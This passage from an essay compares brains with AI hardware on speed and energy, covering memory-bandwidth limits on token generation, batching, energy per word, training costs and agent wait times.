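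The main problem is that the human body needs almost everything the artificial design gives up. A pair of kidneys weighs about 300 grams, runs on about 6 watts, repairs minor damage and goes wherever the patient goes. Producing clean water is a much easier problem, and the largest desalination plants produce hundreds of millions of litres a day. The same principle can therefore give a huge gain or none, depending on what the user needs.

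### Watts's model of hearing

Kurzweil used Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system as his example of premise 3 holding for the brain. Watts founded a company, later called Audience, to turn the model into a product. Its chips split sound into frequency bands, much as the inner ear does, and then used cues such as pitch, timing and direction to group sounds from the same source. This let a phone keep the caller's voice and remove background traffic noise.

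This was a success. Apple put a chip from the company Audience in the iPhone 4 in 2010, and other phone makers used Audience's chips too. But Apple dropped the technology from the iPhone 5 in 2012, and the microphone maker Knowles bought Audience in 2015. Engineers now remove noise mostly with neural networks that learn from recordings of noisy speech, without a detailed model of the auditory system.

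Watts showed that people can extract some of the brain's methods and run them usefully on silicon. The early stages of hearing are a favourable case, though, because researchers can control the sound that goes in and compare it directly with the neural response. The chips only had to process phone calls in real time, so they provide no evidence that engineered systems can run the brain's methods much faster.

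For the brain as a whole, two of the three conditions look promising. The brain uses most of its energy to signal with ions, which a machine can replace with electrons or light, and a company that rents out computing doesn't need hardware that can grow inside a skull. The third condition, that the principle can be separated from the material, is less clear. If thinking depends on chemical signals as heavily as the worm's behaviour seems to, engineers will have to model those signals too, which will use up some of the speed advantage.

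### Whether the brain has a program to copy

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, thinks the usual way of separating principle from material is a mistake. People who call the brain a computer tend to treat its synaptic strengths as the program and its neural firing as the computation. He argues that a program is something a user can change at will to get a chosen result, and that nothing in the brain fits that description.

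He argues that evolution can't be the programmer because it has no goal and the genome doesn't specify synapse strengths. The brain doesn't program itself either. Learning changes its synapses only through particular biological processes, which a cat can't use to make itself play chess.

He also argues that networks of simple model neurons can carry out any logical function only if someone sets the connection strengths. Similarly, a heap of transistors isn't a computer, even though it could compute anything if someone wired it correctly. The researcher decides which quantities in a model stay fixed and which change, whereas synapses in a brain change along with everything else.

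Brette's argument is a good objection to the idea that engineers can copy a finished program from the brain to a faster machine. It is a weaker objection to the idea of reproducing the brain's activity. The weather doesn't run a program, but meteorologists can simulate it well enough to forecast it a day ahead. A model brain could likewise include equations for changing synapses, although they would make it slower and harder to build. The argument also leaves open whether engineers could get the same abilities from a machine that works quite differently.

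### Whether the brain's complexity matters

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that engineers who understand a mechanism might be able to improve it, and that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence of how hard that would be. He argues against the common view that powerful AI must be far away because the brain has some important property that we don't know how to give to a machine and that evolution took a long time to produce.

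He argues that the brain would look just as it does now even if a simple neural network could match it with ten times as many neurons and ten times as much training. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to attack. Evolution would therefore still have favoured a small, intricate brain with many built-in instincts. Some of that complexity may not serve intelligence, since an animal also needs instincts that make it want to survive and breed.

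Kokotajlo's main evidence is flight. A sceptic in the 1890s could have listed many things nobody understood about birds, including how they steer and how they soar without flapping. Kokotajlo guessed that the real obstacle had been engines' power-to-weight ratio. He and a research assistant then collected data on old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Figures from AI Impacts also support him, since the Wright Flyer flew despite scoring only about 0.04 kilogram-metres per joule, some 50 times worse than an albatross.

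If Kokotajlo is right, Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't need premise 1 or premise 2. Engineers could build something as capable as a brain without understanding the brain, whether or not evolution left any waste in it. But Kokotajlo's argument is about whether a substitute would work. It gives no reason to expect the substitute to use less energy than the brain, and the example of the Wright Flyer suggests it would use more.

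One reply is that engine power wasn't enough. Samuel Langley's Aerodrome had an engine with roughly four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' engine, but the aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before their first flight. Kokotajlo accepts that insight decided who flew first, but not in which decade. He had claimed that with engines 100 times more powerful, a very simple craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity would fly. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it stable, so extra power would help less with control than he had suggested.

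A stronger reply is that Kokotajlo chose a favourable example in flight. Fusion or the kidney would have supported the opposite conclusion. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean that intelligence is harder to produce. Kokotajlo calls his example weak evidence and would like a wider study of human attempts to copy nature. The cases here suggest that such a study would find very mixed results, and that engineers did best where they could change the task as well as the design.

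Kokotajlo also says that a good argument against him would have to show that powerful AI needs some property of the brain, and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they can build and train large enough networks. His example is the ability to learn from little data. An AI that manages a company or designs new chips can't make millions of expensive mistakes first, and making networks larger might not help enough. He thinks this argument has the right form, but he doubts some of its claims. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency or its skill at steering.

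## AI systems that do not copy the brain

Language models are the best test so far of Kokotajlo's claim that engineers could match the brain's abilities without understanding it. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. Nobody who built one fully understood how people produce sentences. Zador and colleagues, who are mostly critical of today's AI, credit these models with passing professional exams, writing working software and solving open problems in mathematics. Engineers therefore didn't need Kurzweil's premise 1 for at least these tasks.

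The models' speed and efficiency depend heavily on how many people are using the same chip at once.

### What language models took from neuroscience

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces AI to a 1943 theory of the brain, in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Artificial neurons are still nearly that simple. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights, which correspond to synapses. The networks learned even though their designers left out the timing of spikes, the processing in dendrites and the brain's chemistry.

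*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter, argues that AI has become less like the brain. Ten years ago, the best way to handle language seemed to be networks with loops, which carry a running state from one moment to the next, as the brain does. The transformer, a 2017 design that almost all language models now use, has no loops. It processes all the text so far at once, with a position label on each word, and the growing text is its only short-term memory. It also has no internal clock, so it can't wait ten seconds before answering unless another program does the timing.

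The transformer's central operation is called attention. Zador and colleagues trace it to the way the cortex favours relevant inputs, but The Transmitter argues that it has little to do with what neuroscientists mean by the word. The operation scores how strongly each pair of words is related. This involves multiplying two sets of neural activity, which would be awkward to do with real neurons. The name may reflect a loose analogy that helped the designers, but the mechanism doesn't copy anything known in the brain.

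OpenAI can look up every weight in ChatGPT, but according to The Transmitter, this hasn't led to any deep understanding of how the system works. Kurzweil expected the explanation to come before the machine.

### Why each token takes a trip to memory

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each choice depends on the one before, so the model has to take these steps one after another, and a longer answer needs more of them.

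In the simplest kind of model, every token requires every weight. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. It would just fit in the main memory of an Nvidia H100, but the chip's fastest memory, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, holds only about 84 megabytes, according to Olin-Ammentorp. The weights therefore have to stream in from main memory for each token, and the chip has no room to keep them for the next one. With memory that delivers 3.3 terabytes a second, the limit for one user is

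3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 47 tokens a second

At Olin-Ammentorp's average of two tokens a word, that is about 24 words a second. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 a second, so the model writes about seven times as fast as a person talks. To write a million times as fast as a person talks, it would have to read its weights from memory about 140,000 times faster.

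Reading the weights slows it down far more than the arithmetic does. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations in total. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion such operations a second at this precision, so it could finish them in 0.07 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, 300 times longer, so the arithmetic circuits are idle for nearly all of that time.

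Newer chips have faster memory. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's B200 and 22 for the R200, which went into volume production in 2026. The same model could generate at most 114 tokens a second on the B200 and 314 on the R200, or 17 and 47 times the pace of speech.

Models read much faster than they write because all the words of a document are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads the weights. If arithmetic were the only limit, an H100 running this model could read about 14,000 tokens, or 7,000 words, a second. Most people read about four words a second, so the machine would be well over a thousand times faster.

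Engineers can also speed up text generation by splitting the weights among chips that read their shares at the same time. They can design a model to use only some of its weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights but uses roughly 5 billion per token. A small model can also draft several tokens for a large one to check together. If the draft is good, the large model needs to read its weights only once for all of those tokens.

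Some models, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, start with a block of text that is mostly noise and improve many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. In June, Willison (2026) had DiffusionGemma write code to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it produced 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or nearly 550 a second.

### Measured speeds in 2026

The most capable models run close to the speed in the worked example. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at 54 tokens a second on its fastest setting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports almost the same speed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and an optional fast mode about 2.5 times faster.

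Much higher speeds are available for smaller models on special hardware. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* compares 16 companies that run the same model. Cerebras is the fastest at 1,647 tokens a second, and the slowest service produces about 50. Artificial Analysis also tested Gemma 4, a 31-billion-weight model from Google, on a new system, Groq 3 LPX. NVIDIA, which makes the system and hosted the test in its own data centre, reports a result of 3,431 tokens a second. The fastest measurement is from heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, whose reporter got almost 16,000 tokens a second from a chip made by the start-up Taalas.

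| Model | Hardware or service | Tokens a second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 54 | 8 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 53 | 8 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | Cerebras | 1,647 | 250 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 510 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | about 16,000 | 2,400 times |

The last column assumes two tokens per word. Ordinary English often needs only about 1.3, which would raise every figure in the column by about half, but even the Taalas chip's figure would still be hundreds of times smaller than a million.

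Speech is also an unusually hard speed test for the machine, because people talk far faster than they can compose a good report. However, many models now take extra time to write long private notes before they answer. Artificial Analysis lists an average of about 19 minutes per test task for GPT-6 Astra at its most thorough setting. At its speed of 45 tokens a second, that is enough time to write about 50,000 tokens. One setting lower, it finishes in half the time at almost the same speed per token and scores only slightly worse. The time a job takes therefore depends at least as much on how many tokens the model writes as on how fast it writes them.

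### What the fastest chips give up

The fast systems in the table avoid reading the weights from main memory by keeping them next to the arithmetic circuits, as the brain keeps its synapses on its neurons. They mostly use SRAM, a very fast memory that takes up a lot of room because it needs six transistors for every bit. Each chip in the Groq system can read 150 terabytes a second from its SRAM, about 45 times the rate of an H100's main memory, according to NVIDIA. But each chip holds only 500 megabytes, so a rack of 256 stores 128 gigabytes, less than two H100s can hold.

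Together, those 256 chips could read the weights of a 31-gigabyte model in under a microsecond, which would allow more than a million tokens a second. The measured speed is 291 microseconds per token, so reading the weights accounts for well under 1% of the time if the model fills the rack. Much of the rest is probably spent on communication, because the chips divide up each layer and have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. If the model has 60 layers, each takes about 5 microseconds. Communication delays between chips also limited the speed of the fastest simulations of the cortex.

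NVIDIA reduces these delays by planning every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so that chips don't have to request data or compete for a link. Each chip also sends its results in 320-byte pieces while it is still calculating the rest. These methods make communication faster, but the layers still have to run one after another.

Taalas goes further and builds the weights of a single model into the circuits. Its chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard equipment can make, but holds only 8 billion weights. A 70-billion-weight model would need about nine such chips at the same density. The owner can't switch to a better model without buying a new chip. To save space, Taalas stored most weights in only 3 to 6 bits. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the company, reports that this clearly makes the model's answers worse.

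The other fast services also offer a narrower choice of models. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* lists only gpt-oss-120b, at two settings, and this 2025 model scores just 4 on the firm's index of nine difficult tests. OpenAI says its faster coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, produces over 1,200 tokens a second. So AI systems can run at a few hundred times the speed of human speech, but in 2026 the public measurements of such speeds come from models much less capable than the best.

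All these systems are also fast partly because they are smaller than the brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, assuming each holds 4.7 bits. Even the lower figure is over 800 times the size of the 70-gigabyte model, and an H100 would take 18 seconds to read that much data to produce a single token.

### Batching saves energy and makes each user wait

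Companies put the idle arithmetic circuits to work by batching many users' requests, which makes language models affordable. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token, for a batch of *b* users, as

energy per token ≈ (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k* / *b*

where *k* is the energy to load the weights once and *m* is the extra energy each user's token requires. As *b* grows, each user's share of the loading shrinks towards zero, but *m* stays the same.

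If the H100 draws its full 700 watts throughout and finishes reading the 70-gigabyte model before it starts calculating, *k* is about 15 joules and *m* is about 0.05 joules.

| Users in the batch | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 30 |
| 5 | 46 | 230 | 6 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.7 |
| 300 | 24 | 7,100 | 0.2 |

Serving 300 users at once instead of one cuts the energy per word 150-fold but halves the speed at which each user receives text. Real systems won't match these figures exactly. The chip must also store and read data about every conversation, and the data for 300 long conversations wouldn't fit in the remaining 10 gigabytes of memory. In addition, chips can do some of the reading and calculating at the same time.

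Measurements show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Llama 3.3 70B* reports that a B200 running a 70-billion-weight model processes 6,127 tokens a second in total, while each user gets 50. The total may include tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* explains that serving more users on a chip makes each user's tokens arrive more slowly.

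Serving a single user quickly is therefore expensive. In autumn 2026, Cerebras finished an average test task with gpt-oss-120b in 0.9 minutes for $0.76, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. CoreWeave, the cheapest service, took 11 minutes and charged $0.07. Cerebras was about 12 times faster but cost more than ten times as much. SemiAnalysis reports a worse trade-off for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose fast mode cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Prices include profit and the cost of hardware, so they are only a rough guide to energy use.

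A large batch, or a data centre with thousands of chips, can produce a lot of text per second without any single copy of the model running fast. A thousand copies that each write 50 tokens a second produce 50,000 tokens a second in total, but the extra copies help only when a job splits into independent parts, such as checking a thousand documents or trying a thousand approaches to a proof.

The brain works like a chip with one user, since a person cannot hold 50 separate conversations at once and spread the energy needed to run their synapses across them. The brain also has less need to share this energy, because computation already happens at the synapses. Olin-Ammentorp considers this the brain's main advantage over AI hardware, ahead of its energy per operation.

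### Six joules a word

People and language models now do some of the same jobs, so we can compare how much energy they use per word. Olin-Ammentorp divided the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, which gives 6 joules a word. The figure ranges from 12 joules for the slowest ordinary talkers, at 100 words a minute, to 4 for the fastest, at 300. He then took public measurements of the energy 12 language models used per token on Nvidia chips and doubled them. The models still used markedly less energy per word than people.

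That result depends on batching, which means serving several users at once. By the rough figures in the table, a chip serving one person would use 30 joules a word, five times as much as a human speaker. It would match the speaker at about five users and use far less energy per word at 50. A language model is therefore efficient only when it is shared, which suits a data centre but not a robot that must run its own model.

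It also depends on counting all of the brain's energy use as energy for speech. A person who is talking also sees, balances, breathes and remembers. Olin-Ammentorp replies that these jobs aren't optional, so they belong in the total. That is fair if the question is how much energy it takes to sustain a human speaker. But if hard mental work adds only about one watt, as brain scans suggest, and talking is similar, the extra energy for each word is about 0.3 joules, about the same as for a well-used chip.

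Counting the whole body's energy use is just as reasonable, since a brain can't talk without a body. At 100 watts, the body uses 30 joules per word. Defensible figures for a person therefore range from 0.3 to 30 joules per word, and the choice between them matters more than any detail of the hardware.

The machine's figure depends just as much on what it includes. Sharma notes that cooling and other overheads typically make a data centre's total power 1.2 to 1.5 times what the computers use. The correction is much larger for models that write private notes. If a model uses 50,000 tokens to produce a 1,000-word answer, it has used 50 tokens for each word the user sees, instead of two.

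A word is also a poor unit of work, because saying something thoughtless takes the same 6 joules per word as saying something wise at the same speed. The comparison is most convincing for routine jobs such as summarising a document, where a person and a model might produce text of similar quality.

### An estimate that favours the brain

Sharma reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May 2026. He estimates that the brain does about 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule as digital hardware (1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude). He assumes that the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on 20 watts, and that AI hardware in real use does 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. Those assumptions actually give a ratio of 50 to 5,000, slightly more than he states.

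Olin-Ammentorp and Sharma disagree partly because they count the brain's operations differently. Olin-Ammentorp treats each synaptic event as one operation, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule. Sharma's range allows for extra work in dendrites and for slower chemical signals, which makes his totals 14 to 140 times higher. He stresses that the count has no agreed definition, and he uses the brain only as a rough yardstick.

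The two also treat the hardware differently. By Sharma's figures, a B200 can theoretically reach 40 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. He uses a figure 40 times lower for real work, which seems sensible because chips spend so much time waiting for memory. Using the theoretical maximum with Olin-Ammentorp's count for the brain would make the chip slightly more efficient than the brain.

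But the main reason for the disagreement is that operations and words are different units. We can see this by taking Sharma's middle estimate for the brain, 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, and applying his hardware figure to the 70-billion-weight model.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Operations per word | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
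| Joules per word | 6 | 0.28 |

On these numbers, the brain does 500 times more operations per joule but uses 21 times more energy per word, because it does about 10,000 times more operations per word. Both comparisons could therefore be right. The brain may be the more efficient machine even if the language model's method needs fewer operations to produce text, perhaps because the model does nothing else.

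This is mildly encouraging for Kurzweil's argument. He expected engineers to gain by refining the brain's methods, and here a different method seems to save far more operations than the hardware wastes. However, the saving holds only to the extent that the two methods can do the same things. Sharma also writes that a brain outperforms hundreds or thousands of watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition. He infers this from operation counts rather than from a test in which people and machines did the same task, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

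Either lead could change within a few years. Olin-Ammentorp projects from the trend in AI chips that a multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic event within a decade. Progress isn't steady, though. Sharma points out that, on some measures, the R200 does no more operations per joule than the B200 because it draws about twice the power. Its main improvement is faster memory.

### What it takes to learn

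Brains have a much clearer advantage in learning. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body here, because people use all of it to gather experience. At 100 watts, 25 years comes to

100 watts × 25 × 8,766 hours ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

A person uses about 22 megawatt-hours of energy over 25 years, of which the brain uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp finds that 22 megawatt-hours is roughly enough to train a language model with 10 billion weights, which is a small model by current standards. Zador and colleagues put the energy to train a leading model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, or about 2,300 times what a person uses in 25 years.

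The gap in reading is larger still. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 18 trillion words at two tokens a word. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day, every day for 25 years, would hear about 1.75 billion words, one ten-thousandth of the models' training text. Most people probably encounter a tenth as many words as that or fewer.

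People learn from much more than words. Zador and colleagues give the example of a child who has spent months picking up objects before hearing the word "heavy", whereas a language model has only seen which words appear near it. People may also take in at least as much raw data as a language model. If an optic nerve carries roughly 10 million bits a second, a common estimate, 25 years of waking vision through one eye comes to about 660 trillion bytes, while Qwen3's training text would fill about 100 trillion. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so a lack of pictures can't be the main reason that models need so many words.

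Evolution may explain more of the difference. Zador and colleagues note that training usually starts from random weights, while a baby starts with brain areas and connections partly shaped by natural selection over many generations. A fair comparison would count some of that history as part of the child's learning. Nobody knows how to convert it into joules or words, but the genome is too small to have passed on much specific knowledge.

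Anyone can copy a trained model, an advantage that Kurzweil pointed out long ago. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day from age 25 to 65, the energy used in their first 25 years adds about 340 joules to each word, compared with the 6 joules it takes to say it. For a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train, the training energy would fall to 340 joules per word once its copies had written about 530 billion words. A thousand chips, each writing a thousand words a second, would write that many in six days. A model needs far more energy than a person to learn a skill, but it may need less per use if enough people want that skill.

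This advantage applies only to knowledge that many users share. Most deployed models stop learning when their training ends, as Zador and colleagues observe, whereas a doctor improves with each patient. Batching makes this hard to change, because one read of the weights can serve 50 users only if they all use the same weights. If each user's copy learned by rewriting its weights, the chip would have to read 50 different sets, and the energy per word would climb back towards 30 joules. Engineers can avoid some of this by giving each user a small set of extra weights or by saving notes as text, but neither changes most of what the model knows. Taalas's chip, the fastest in the table, can't change its main weights at all.

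### Waiting for people and programs

A faster model reduces only the time spent waiting for the model, rather than for an experiment, a person or another program. A Taalas chip generates 16,000 tokens a second, or about 8,000 words, which a person would need over half an hour to read. If someone has to check that text before work can continue, a chip ten times faster would save less than a second.

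The same limit applies in software engineering even when no person is involved. NVIDIA calculates that 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code take 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second but only about 1.5 seconds on its Groq system. A coding system usually tests its program after each change. If those tests take 30 seconds, the whole cycle falls from 80 seconds to 31.5, so writing 33 times faster makes the work only about 2.5 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. Another tenfold increase in writing speed would save only about 1.4 seconds per cycle.

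OpenAI reported a modest speedup in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer through its screen. In simulated tests on a set of tasks called OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 and succeeded less often. If Astra spent all 40 minutes writing at 54 tokens a second, a chip as fast as Taalas's could in principle finish the same task in about eight seconds. But if Astra spent even ten of those minutes waiting for programs to open and pages to load, no chip could make the task more than four times faster.

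OpenAI also rewrote the harness, the program that connects the model to the computer it operates. The new harness and Astra's own efficiency together made tasks on another test, Mind2Web, finish 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol.
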